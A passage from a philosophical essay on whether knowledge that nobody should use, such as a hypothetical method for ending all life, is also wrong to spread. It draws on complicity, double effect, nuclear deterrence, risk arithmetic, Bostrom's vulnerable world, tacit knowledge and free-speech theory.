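Someone who posts the life-ending method is more like the arms vendor. They may not know who will use the method, but there is no doubt what the user would be doing.

The word "wrongly" in this definition makes the premise close to circular. Howard includes it because many ordinary activities contribute to crime without being wrong. A company that runs parking garages could guarantee that no crime took place in them only by closing them all, which he does not think it has to do. But we cannot tell whether someone who spreads a method is complicit until we know whether spreading it was a wrongful contribution, which is what the premise was supposed to establish.

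Howard's test for a wrongful contribution is whether the person failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it, given the costs to them and to the public, which brings us back to comparing costs and benefits. But his discussion of gun makers helps explain why it matters that the life-ending method has no rightful use. Gun makers have to make crimes with their products less likely, but they do not have to stop selling guns, mainly because the police and the army need weapons for legitimate work. Keeping the life-ending method secret would not deprive anyone of a tool they could rightly use.

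Complicity may add to the risk premise when each contribution is very small. Suppose a hundred websites have already published the method and another copies it. A few more people may read it, but the added risk could be negligible. Douglas suggests that a scientist might still have a reason not to join a group that together wrongfully enables misuse. He compares this with climate change, where many people think they should reduce their carbon footprint even if their own consumption makes no significant difference. This gives the latest website's owner a reason not to copy the method, but it seems much weaker than the first publisher's reason not to publish it.

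Being complicit is also not always wrong overall. Howard describes a humanitarian organisation that can reach people in need only by bribing a warlord, who spends some of the money on bullets. He thinks the organisation is complicit in the killings and owes something to the victims, but could still be justified in paying if it saves enough lives. Similarly, someone with a very good further reason to spread a dangerous method might be right to do so and still owe something to the people it harmed.

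### Supplying a means that has no rightful use

According to the means premise, if no one may carry out a method, no one may supply it. This premise comes closest to what Müller says, and it does not require anyone to estimate probabilities. Unlike the risk premise, it rules out publishing the design for breaking up the Moon.

This premise is too strict, however. Suppose an antique dealer sells a museum a thumbscrew, whose only function is to crush people's thumbs, which we can assume nobody should ever do. The dealer has done nothing wrong. Someone might reply that displaying the thumbscrew is a rightful use of it. But if "use" means drawing on something, every piece of information has a rightful use, and the premise never applies to information. If "use" means doing what the thing is for, the premise wrongly implies that the dealer did wrong. The obvious repair is to forbid supplying such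 a thing to people who might use it that way, which is the risk premise again.

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke defends a more moderate duty in her chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*. She asks whether the doctrine of double effect can help with dual-use research. The doctrine, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence, holds that it can be permissible to cause a bad effect one foresees, even when it would be wrong to intend it. This is permissible only if the act is good or at least indifferent in itself, the person does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to compensate for the bad.

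In Uniacke's main example, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. If she swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, she will hit a pedestrian. The doctrine permits her to swerve because hitting the pedestrian is not part of what she is trying to do and more people would otherwise be in danger. It would not permit her to swerve into a pedestrian to save a dog.

With dangerous research, the bad effect is usually less certain, and somebody else brings it about. Uniacke compares this with taking a job as a bartender, knowing that even with due care one will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk. She proposes that people are accountable for what another person does if they can reasonably foresee it and they provide the means or the opportunity. From this she derives a strong but not absolute duty not to provide others with the means of doing harm. Anyone who has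 provided such means also has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm.

Someone who posts the life-ending method out of vanity can truthfully say that they do not want anyone to die. The doctrine of double effect still does not excuse them, because satisfying their vanity could not compensate for the danger. If posting the method has no good effect at all, nothing can offset the bad one, so the doctrine leads to the same verdict as weighing the harms against the benefits.

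Weighing harms against benefits and applying the doctrine can lead to different conclusions when publication has a real benefit. Imagine that an activist publishes a recipe for a poison in the hope that a first atrocity will shock governments into banning its ingredients. Publication might save lives overall, so its benefits would outweigh its harms. But the atrocity would be the means of getting the ban, which the doctrine does not allow. People who accept the doctrine therefore have to ask how publication would produce a benefit, as well as how large the benefit would be.

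Uniacke's emphasis on providing means also makes silence easier to defend than publication, even if both carry some risk. In another of her examples, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. Refusing to tell does not give the Gestapo the means to hurt the hostage, and she thinks it is much more contentious whether the person who refuses is responsible for the torture. Likewise, if the finder of the life-ending method says nothing and somebody else later discovers it, the finder has not given that person the means to use it.

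York favors silence less strongly, because he pairs his duty not to publish with a duty to publish arguments that would make serious harm sufficiently less likely, unless publishing them has comparable drawbacks. Someone who applied both duties to methods might have a duty to publish a dangerous one, and not merely an excuse for doing so, if publishing it would prevent more harm than it risked.

### Kavka's challenge and how far it applies

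Philosophers writing about nuclear weapons debated a similar inference, from the wrongness of using a weapon to the wrongness of threatening people with it. Dworkin names Anthony Kenny as reasoning from the wrongness of using nuclear weapons to a wider condemnation. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny divides those who reject full-scale nuclear war but defend nuclear deterrence into two groups. Some think the weapons have a few legitimate uses. Others accept that they have none but still defend keeping them as a deterrent. The second position is harder to defend, and Kavka's argument is the best-known attempt to do so.

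Kavka argues against the Wrongful Intentions Principle. The dissertation *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* applies this principle to conditional plans, so that if an act would be wrong in some situation, planning to do it if that situation arises is also wrong. This is plausible because someone who intends to poison a neighbour if the neighbour builds a fence has made the neighbour's death more likely, and usually nothing good comes of the intention.

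The intention to retaliate in Kavka's example is different, because it makes a nuclear attack less likely. His later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* says that such an intention appears to be evil but may "pave the road to heaven", because it can prevent serious offences without harming anyone. Its benefit doesn't depend on anyone carrying it out, just as a further reason for spreading information doesn't depend on anyone using the information.

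If Kavka is right, it is not always wrong to intend an act that would be wrong to perform. It would then be surprising if it were always wrong to spread information that is wrong to use, since the person spreading it may not intend to use it. David Lewis agrees with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but warns against assuming that every case of deterrence is paradoxical in this way. Kavka's argument is best understood as describing an exception to the usual principle that intending a wrong act is wrong.

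Spreading the life-ending method would not normally fall under a similar exception. The nation's intention to retaliate is defensible because it reduces the chance of nuclear war, while telling more people how to kill everyone ordinarily increases the chance that someone will. A closer parallel to the nation's case would be telling a software company about a security flaw so that it can fix the flaw before criminals find it. The nation's leaders can also change their minds when the moment to retaliate comes, unless they have built something like Kahn's doomsday machine, whereas someone who has published a method cannot control what its readers decide.

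Müller also cannot use the Wrongful Intentions Principle to support his own argument. The finder who leaves a notebook on a train has no wrongful intention, yet Müller counts this as spreading the method if another passenger reads it. On the other hand, Kavka saw a difficulty in his own position that spreading a method does not involve. He thought that a rational and morally good leader could not sincerely intend to do what the leader knew to be wrong, and might have to become a worse person to deter an attack, whereas a person can tell a colleague about a dangerous method without becoming any worse.

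Kavka poses a serious challenge to the unqualified claim that whatever leads to a wrong act is also wrong. The challenge does not refute Müller's argument, because that argument applies only where there is no further reason, and Kavka's nation has an excellent one.

### Whether the two classes of information coincide

Müller also claims that the information nobody should use is the same as the information nobody should spread. This is true only if all information that is always wrong to use is also wrong to spread, and vice versa.

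His treatment of dual-use knowledge is inconsistent with the second half of this claim. He accepts that bombs and poisons have rare justified uses, but still wants to keep instructions for making them from most people. The comparison supports him, because if rightful uses are rare, B₁ is small and the danger can easily outweigh it. But then it can be wrong to spread information that is not always wrong to use, and the class of information that should not circulate is larger than the class that is always wrong to use.

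Müller could reply that bomb-making instructions do not belong to the class of information nobody should spread, because it is right to give them to some people. He says that some dangerous information should not spread at all, while other information should spread only in a very limited way. He also thinks society needs doctors who specialise in poisons and technicians who specialise in bombs. On this interpretation, information is wrong to spread only if it would be wrong to tell it to anyone at all.

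This removes one problem but creates another. It is always wrong to follow a manual for abusing children, but detectives may need to read it to recognise the methods it describes and protect the victims. Müller wants experts because we can never be sure that nobody will use a dangerous technique, and this reason applies at least as well to techniques that have no rightful use. So some information that is always wrong to use would not be wrong to spread in this strict sense. The information that is always wrong to use is therefore not the same as the information that is wrong to spread, whether spreading means telling the public or telling anyone at all.

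The "no further reason" clause has the same effect. Under it, the wrongness of every use makes spreading wrong only when there is no other reason to spread the information. The classes would therefore coincide only if there were no such reason in any case where every use is wrong. Müller says only that he does not see one for the life-ending method, and a single example could not show that there is none across a whole class.

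He is also only partly right that spreading such information is wrong *because* its use is always wrong. If the risk premise is the best link between use and spread, spreading is wrong because it endangers other people. The fact that every use is wrong matters because it rules out the usual defence of spreading dangerous knowledge, that somebody could put it to good use.

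## How much danger spreading adds

When the person who found the life-ending method tells a friend, the number of people who could kill everyone rises from one to two. Müller assumes this makes the world more dangerous, and he is surely right. But if spreading the method has any benefit, someone has to estimate how much danger it adds and compare the two.

### Many holders

Suppose N people hold the method, and each has the same small chance p of carrying it out in a given year, whether from hatred, delusion or carelessness. If they act independently, the chance that none of them carries it out is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

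1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose nearly everyone is trustworthy, and p, the chance that a given holder uses the method in a year, is one in a million. With 10,000 holders, the chance that someone uses it is about 1% a year. With a million holders, it is about 63%. The expected number of users is then one a year, but the chance is below 100% because some years would have two or more users and others none.

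The risk also builds up over time. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation will last when some of its members can end it. On his model, 10,000 holders, each with a p of one in a million, would have an even chance of ending civilisation within about 70 years. He puts the present number of holders at roughly two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but thinks biotechnology could raise it enormously. To estimate roughly how many people might be able to exploit some future discovery, he counted the names on papers about genetic techniques over eight years and found almost 180,000 that appeared on five or more. If that many people held the life-ending method, the risk at the same p would be about 16% a year.

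By the same formula, the second holder adds a risk of one in a million a year. The 10,001st adds 99% as much, and even after a million people have the method, a newcomer adds more than a third as much. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million annual risk means 8,000 expected deaths a year. The fact that thousands of people already know the method is therefore a poor reason to tell one more.

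Much depends on the assumption that holders act independently and are all alike. Here are three ways for a million holders to have an average p of one in a million:

| How the million holders differ | Chance of use in a year |
|---|---|
| Each has a chance of one in a million, independently of the others | 63% |
| One is certain to act and the rest never would | 100% |
| It is equally likely that nobody would ever act, or that everyone has a chance of two in a million | 43% |

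Sotos discusses a case like the second row, in which someone acquires the ability in order to end civilisation. One such person is enough, however reliable everyone else is. So it matters who learns the method as well as how many do, and anyone who posts it online gives up control over both. The third row describes our ignorance about human nature. We may be wrong about how many people would ever do such a thing, and if so, the same error applies to everyone who knows the method.

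Links between holders can also lower the risk. A million soldiers who act only on one general's orders are closer to one holder than to a million. Nobody knows the true value of p, so none of these percentages is a forecast. But they show that a secret that is fairly safe with ten people can be very unsafe with a million people of the same sort.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

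In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard sees at once that he must keep his discovery secret. But he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Eventually, people destroy many cities for all sorts of reasons, including curiosity about what would happen.

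Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so his hypothesis covers much smaller disasters than the one in Müller's example.

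The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort could produce something that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The life-ending method is both easier to use and more destructive, since one person can use it and nobody survives.

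Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of claims that the world is already heading that way because guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He has not seen anyone produce data showing this trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Hanson also worries that extreme cases lead to bad laws, and that existing institutions handle such cases especially badly.

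Hanson's data are good evidence against the claimed trend, but a weaker reason to expect that no such technology will turn up. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet whose sands could burn, but whose atmosphere normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants have never seen a serious fire and would find the idea absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry. After that, one of them could easily set the whole surface alight. Until someone did, their data on the damage individuals can do would look as reassuring as Hanson's.

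### Whether harming is easier than benefiting

Well-meaning holders may not make up for the dangerous ones. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that it is generally easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians any day they wanted to, but few will ever get the chance to save as many lives. And someone who saves a life can take full credit only if nobody else would have saved it.

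Persson and Savulescu warned in an earlier paper that making people cleverer would speed up science and so give a malicious minority new ways of doing harm. Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that they overstate the risks of faster progress and undervalue its benefits, which might include the means of our survival.

Both sides may be right. A single act can easily do more harm than any other single act does good, but good acts add up, and over the centuries medicine and farming have probably done more good than murderers have done harm. That is a reason to be relaxed about spreading most knowledge, but it doesn't apply to the life-ending method, because one use would leave nobody to benefit.

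### Knowing how and being able

In the examples so far, every holder could carry out the method. In real life, most people who read dangerous instructions could not follow them, so N should count only those who could. Sotos counts this way when he puts the number of holders at two, even though the basic design of nuclear weapons is fairly well known. If a million people read a method but only one in a thousand can use it, N is 1,000, and the risk in the first example falls from 63% to 0.1% a year.

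In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few physicists to design a nuclear bomb. They had recent doctorates, no weapons experience and no access to secret material. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. This suggests that secrecy about the physics was a weak barrier even then. But they only had to produce a design on paper, and when they wanted to test something, laboratory staff told them the likely result.

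In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied what such a design leaves out and distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge. By their definitions, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and copied impersonally, as in a computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could.

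In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could fade and the weapons could be partly uninvented. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country would need besides skill, including processing plants, money and institutions capable of managing a large construction project.

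Bostrom writes that we can invent but cannot "un-invent". He and the sociologists disagree less than they seem to, because he is thinking of a technology that needs no special skill. If one page of instructions is enough, there is no skill to lose, and anyone who finds the page can start again.

Biology is now the field where people worry most about amateurs. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that do-it-yourself biologists could supply terrorists with the knowledge and tools they need. Douglas and Savulescu, in *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge* (2010), also warn against overstating the risk, because someone who makes a dangerous organism must still turn it into a weapon. But they expect the technology to become cheaper and more portable, whereas nuclear technology will probably stay bulky and expensive.

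*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners overcome the practical barriers. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

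The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They say that newer tools and more practised users might do better, and that their results should not serve as a worst-case estimate. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most people with bad intentions do not.

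This evidence suggests that few real instructions come close to Müller's example. That is a reason to doubt that catastrophic knowledge is common, and to check whether readers could do what a text describes before assuming they can. But the evidence doesn't settle what to do about Müller's method. Catastrophic knowledge is by definition something a holder can carry out with means within reach, so tacit skill and rare materials are not obstacles. If Müller's method turned out to need several thousand engineers, it would not be catastrophic knowledge for most of its readers.

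### Someone else will find it

The finder might say that silence is pointless because somebody else will soon discover the method. Douglas considers this as a defence of scientists who do not want to think about how others will use their work. He says he is not qualified to judge how often it is true, but he raises three doubts.

Individual scientists sometimes do slow things down. In late 2011 and early 2012 there was a fierce debate about two studies, by the groups of Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 the researchers and a number of colleagues agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, even though it was voluntary and any of them could have broken it. Douglas thinks that a delay of months or years could be long enough to bring in new rules or develop defences.

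He also points out that discoveries build on one another, so a short delay in one area may cause longer delays elsewhere. His last reply is the earlier point about complicity, which applies even if staying silent achieves nothing.

The H5N1 pause is good evidence, but it comes from a rather favourable case, because the people who could do the work were few, knew one another and needed special laboratories. In Bostrom's story, any inventive science student eventually works out the secret, and it is hard to imagine all of them keeping to an agreement. Easy methods therefore most need to be kept secret and are also the hardest to keep secret.

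Even if someone else finds the method, they may also keep it secret, and then two people would know it instead of a million. If ten people find it and each publishes because one of the others would have done so anyway, each is using the other nine as an excuse for something none of them had to do. But with that many finders, the secret gets out if just one of them misjudges the danger and publishes.

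In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Douglas argues that when others might make the same discovery, holding back does not guarantee safety. A scientist should therefore compare the expected value of going ahead with that of holding back.

For example, suppose publication creates a risk of 1% a year until a defence arrives, and the defence will arrive in 20 years whatever anyone does. If the finder publishes now, the total risk is about 18%. If the finder keeps quiet and somebody else publishes in five years, it is about 14%. The five-year delay saves more than 300 million lives in expectation, even though the information still gets published.

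The gain depends on the defence being developed whether or not the method is public. If nobody can start work on a defence until the method is public, and the work then takes 20 years, a five-year delay only postpones the same 18% risk. Five more years of safety are still worth something, but much less than a reduction in the risk. The finder therefore needs to consider what other people could do with the extra time, as well as how much time there is.

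### Tiny probabilities

This arithmetic can go badly wrong if we treat the death of all life as infinitely bad, as many people are tempted to do because they feel that nothing could compensate for it. Any chance of it, however small, would then outweigh every finite benefit. Almost any scientific finding has some minute chance of helping someone, in some unforeseeable way, to discover how to kill everyone. A chemist with a better recipe for glue would therefore have to keep it secret, and nearly all science would have to stop.

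Stopping would not be safe either, because the glue might one day hold together the spacecraft that pushes an asteroid away from the Earth. If extinction is infinitely bad, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so comparing them gives no answer. Hanson makes a similar point about policy, where unlikely disasters that call for more government have to be weighed against unlikely disasters that call for less.

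The obvious remedy is to treat extinction as enormously bad but not infinitely so, though the risk this allows depends on how many future people we count. If extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths, a publication expected to save one life is worth an extinction risk of up to one in eight billion, and the chemist can probably go ahead. But a publication expected to save a million lives would be worth a risk of up to one in 8,000, which seems far too high. If we also count eight trillion future people whom extinction would prevent from living, the limit for saving a million lives drops to about one in eight million. The limit gets closer to zero as we count more people, and there is no obvious number at which to stop.

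Another remedy is to ignore any risk below some fixed level, as York's threshold allows. This permits ordinary science, but small risks add up. If a million publications each carry a risk of one in ten million, each risk looks negligible, but together they come to nearly 10%. Such a threshold has to apply to the general practice of publishing such things, not to each publication on its own.

People are also bad at estimating very small probabilities. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute. Bostrom uses this case to warn that when experts call a risk negligible, their analysis may contain a hidden mistake. So a rule that allowed risks below one in a trillion would be of little use, because nobody could tell which risks those were.

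Evidence seems a better basis for the threshold than a number. Douglas says misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to turn the knowledge into a weapon and evidence that somebody wants to. Douglas and Savulescu describe several tests a reviewer might apply. A precautionary test requires that there be no serious risk of harm, and could stifle science if people tend to overstate risks. A "proactionary" test requires only that there be no clear and immediate risk of misuse. This is too lenient for the life-ending method, because the finder may not know who would want to use it, or when.

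For harm on that scale, a known mechanism should probably be enough to count against publication, even without evidence that anyone plans to use it. This test would count against publishing the life-ending method but not the glue, because nobody can say how the glue would kill everyone. It would not have stopped the first chemists on Nielsen's planet before the discovery of fire, and a rule strict enough to stop them would have banned chemistry.

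## Reasons for spreading that come from the value of knowledge and from free speech

If there is a known way for a text to get everyone killed, its author needs a very good reason to publish it. Müller saw no reason to publish the life-ending method except the principle that information should be free. But defenders of open science and free speech have given other reasons, unrelated to safety. They argue that knowledge is good in itself, that censors make mistakes, that adults should make up their own minds, and that people need to talk in order to think.

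A reason for doing something can lapse or be outweighed. Suppose someone has promised to drive a friend to the airport. If the airline cancels the flight, the reason for the drive lapses, and the driver can stay at home without owing an apology. If the driver stops to help at an accident, the reason for the drive still holds, but the accident outweighs it and the friend deserves an apology. Müller's argument requires that there be no further reason for spreading the method, so a reason that lapses doesn't affect it. But if the danger only outweighs the reason, there is a further reason, and it might outweigh the danger in a case where less is at stake.

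### Knowledge as a good in itself

Edward Teller said that ignorance is never preferable to knowledge, "especially if the knowledge is terrible". Müller presents this as one of two views that physicists held once they had the atomic bomb. He sides with the other view, that as few people as possible should have information about nuclear weapons. He attributes it to Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

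WIST (2021), a collection of quotations, dates Teller's remark to a 1994 interview in which he recalled the debate about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 most members of the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, thought the United States should not undertake the programme. Teller seems to have believed that it is always better to find out how a weapon works, without wanting to tell everyone. OSTI's *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy* summarises notes he prepared for a 1989 meeting. He wanted the government to keep fewer secrets and to keep them for a limited time, but he accepted that it should protect precise technical details vital to national security.

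Oppenheimer's statements were sometimes closer to Teller's maxim than Teller's own were. In November 1945, he told the scientists of Los Alamos that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is" (*Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, 1945). He said that scientists must place the highest value on sharing their knowledge with anyone who is interested, and must be willing to take the consequences. He was defending science in general and did not propose handing out bomb designs, but anyone who followed his words literally would have to publish the life-ending method.

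Douglas quotes another remark of Oppenheimer's, that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. This may be tolerable if they keep the result to themselves while they argue, since publishing it would leave them little to decide.

It is also doubtful that all information is good in itself. Himma (2004), in *The moral significance of the internet in information*, argues that being informative does not show that something has value, either in itself or as a means to something else. Knowing how many hairs George Bush has on his head, for example, would not make anyone a better person. Himma thinks the most plausible view is that the pursuit of knowledge is good in itself, not the facts people end up with. If so, the finder of the life-ending method has already had most of the benefit, and readers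 who are simply told the method would get little of it. But the hair example does not show that this method is worthless to know, since it would probably reveal something deep about biology or physics.

Fallis, in *Epistemic Value Theory and Information Ethics* (2004), accepts that knowledge is intrinsically good, much as happiness is. He gives the example of a disaffected teenager who learns from a manual how to make bombs. As far as knowledge goes, this outcome is better than one in which the teenager stays ignorant, but it is worse all things considered. Fallis holds that knowledge keeps its value even when it leads to bad consequences, though something else can outweigh that value. He leaves open how to compare the two.

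Fallis also asks whether we should count how many different things people know or how many people know each thing. He points out that Andrew Wiles's discovery of the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was much more valuable than another mathematician learning an existing proof of some other theorem. This weakens the case for publishing the life-ending method, because the finder already knows it and publication would only increase the number of people who do.

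Douglas argues that even if knowledge is valuable in itself, it does not follow that it matters more than anything else. If knowledge has both intrinsic value and good or bad applications, the natural view is that both count. He adds that if the intrinsic value of knowledge always came first, societies would have to spend vastly more on science, and should pay for health care, education and defence only as far as these helped science.

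Even this extreme view does not support publishing the life-ending method, because dead people know nothing. Suppose each person alive knows a million things. If everyone learned the method, the total amount of knowledge would rise by one part in a million, but if anyone used it, the total would fall to zero. Publishing the method therefore lowers the expected total if it raises the chance of extinction by more than about one in a million. If knowing the method were worth a thousand ordinary facts, the limit would be about one in a thousand. If a million people knew the method and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the risk would pass either limit almost at once.

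This calculation uses the total amount of knowledge. Alvin Goldman, the epistemologist whose theory Fallis builds on, prefers the average per person, but the average is undefined if nobody is left alive. Fallis thinks the total is probably the better measure whenever the outcomes contain different numbers of people.

The value of knowledge is therefore a real but weak reason to publish the method, and the danger outweighs it even for people who care only about knowledge. But those people might have to let everyone learn how to make a small bomb, because a bomb that killed ten people would destroy little of the world's knowledge. This seems a good reason to reject the view that only knowledge matters.

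### The bare principle that information should be free

The slogan that information must be free can mean at least three things: that nobody may stop people from spreading information, that spreading information is never wrong, or that there is always some reason to spread it.

If the right to free speech means that nobody may interfere with speech, it does not conflict with Müller's conclusion that spreading the life-ending method is wrong, since people may have a right to do some things that are wrong.

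If it means that spreading information is never wrong, then citing it against Müller begs the question. A landlord would make the same mistake by answering a blind tenant who argues for a guide dog exception with "the building allows no animals". The tenant already knows the rule and is asking whether it should be so strict.

But Müller is open to the same charge. He can say there is no further reason to spread the method only because he has set the principle aside, and a believer in the principle will reply that he has set aside the one reason that matters. Müller concedes this in a bracketed remark that limits his argument to readers willing to doubt the principle. By the last page, however, he has dropped that qualification and writes that it "seems clear" that such slogans are false, which his argument cannot show to someone who believes the principle.

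Müller could avoid arguing in a circle by asking the believer directly whether it would be all right to post the method online. Nearly everyone will say no, because everyone might die. They can say this without any view about freedom of information, so their answer can fairly count as evidence against the principle. This argument from catastrophic knowledge doesn't depend on the claim that there is no further reason to spread the method. A stubborn believer can still answer yes without contradiction, but can no longer complain that Müller has assumed his conclusion.

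Müller also says he has no argument to offer readers who rank freedom of information above all other values, but there is a fairly good one. If someone used the method, nobody would be left to inform, and freedom of information would end. People who want as much of this freedom as possible, for as long as possible, therefore have a strong reason to keep the method secret. The only people who could consistently disagree are those who would never restrict information, even when a single restriction would preserve the freedom for everyone else.

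If the slogan means that there is always a reason to spread information, its defenders have to explain what that reason is. Himma concludes that people have no fundamental right to information as such. Morality may protect their interest in some kinds of information, but it does so because of other, more basic rights. If he is correct, the slogan at best summarizes other, more specific reasons, and adding it to them would count the same thing twice. Fallis similarly warns that someone who has counted the happiness that useful knowledge leads to should not count its usefulness again.

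### Mill's argument from fallibility

Mill gave the most famous of these reasons in *On Liberty*. A suppressed opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth, which people will discover only through free discussion. Even if the opinion is completely false, people who never have to answer it will come to hold the correct view as a prejudice and forget the grounds for it.

Hardly any of this applies to instructions. The person who finds the life-ending method hides it because it works, so Mill's warning to censors, that what they suppress may be true, gives that person no reason to share it. People can also remember why killing everyone is wrong without having a working method for doing it.

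Goldman has questioned Mill's argument, arguing that some restrictions on speech protect people from error. Fallis sees this as a disagreement about how to weigh true beliefs against false ones. Goldman's objection does not help Müller, because keeping the method secret would deprive people of a true belief without preventing any false ones.

Mill also relied on discussion to limit the harm that opinions do. He thought newspapers should be free to print an accusation against corn dealers that could deserve punishment if made to a mob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that Mill would restrict dangerous speech only when there is no time for discussion before the harm occurs. Corn dealers can write to the newspaper to deny the accusation, and readers may change their minds. But no reply can stop instructions from working. Even if a year of debate persuaded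 almost every reader not to use the life-ending method, all of them would still know how to use it.

The argument from fallibility applies to the finder's own judgements, since the finder may be wrong that the method works or that every use of it would be wrong. But people don't need to know the method to debate, as Smart and Knutsson have, whether it could ever be right to kill everyone. Somebody else may have to see the method to find out whether it works, which could be a reason to show it to a competent colleague, but hardly to the whole world.

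It is harder to say what to do if the instructions follow easily from a general theory. Suppose physicists could hide the method only by hiding a new theory of matter. They would then be suppressing an opinion about how the world is, and all of Mill's reasons would apply. For example, if the theory contained a mistake, nobody outside the group could correct it. So Mill's argument applies to the theory, though not to the bare instructions, and the physicists would have to show that the danger outweighs it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of lecture notes, points out that Mill's view always allows for this, because he defends free speech by the value of spreading the truth, which can conflict with other values, such as security.

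### Hearers who make up their own minds

T. M. Scanlon wanted a defence of free speech that did not depend on how much good the truth does. In 1972 he proposed what he called the Millian Principle, which says that a government may not justify restricting expression by appealing to either of two kinds of harm:

- the harm to people of coming to believe something false because of what they heard;
- the harm done by people who acted on what they heard, if its only contribution was to make them think the act was worth doing.

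Scanlon argued for the principle by asking what authority autonomous people could accept. Such people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They could accept a government that punished them for breaking the law, but not one that also decided which arguments they could hear about whether to obey it.

The Millian Principle does not protect all speech that leads to crime. Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers an easy way for anyone to make nerve gas at home, and he thought the law could clearly stop the inventor from handing out the recipe. The principle does not protect the inventor because he is giving people the means to do something they may already want to do, rather than a reason to do it.

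The life-ending method is like the inventor's recipe on a larger scale. People who never learn it can still hear every argument for and against killing everyone and reach their own conclusion. They only lack the ability to act on that conclusion. A shop that refuses to sell dynamite to strangers doesn't insult their intelligence, and the same seems true of a finder who keeps the method secret. The autonomy of hearers, as Scanlon understood it in 1972, therefore gives no reason to spread the method.

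It can be hard to tell whether information gives someone a reason to act or the means to do so. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone tells a robber that a certain bank has lax security. This gives the robber a reason to choose that bank and also helps him rob it. Telling him the combination of the safe is similar, since the robbery might not seem worth doing without it. In the same way, someone who vaguely hates the human race might start to think seriously about ending it after learning that it would take only an afternoon.

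At first sight, the wording of the principle covers these cases. It excludes a harm only if the speech did nothing more than make the act seem worth doing. The safe's combination would also help a robber who had already decided to steal, so the government may take the resulting robbery into account. The same is true of the life-ending method.

However, most useful facts would help somebody who had already decided to do wrong. A newspaper that exposes a bank's poor security to embarrass its managers also helps robbers, but that alone should not justify banning the story. So we can use the distinction between reasons and means to decide when a government may consider a danger, but not how much weight to give it.

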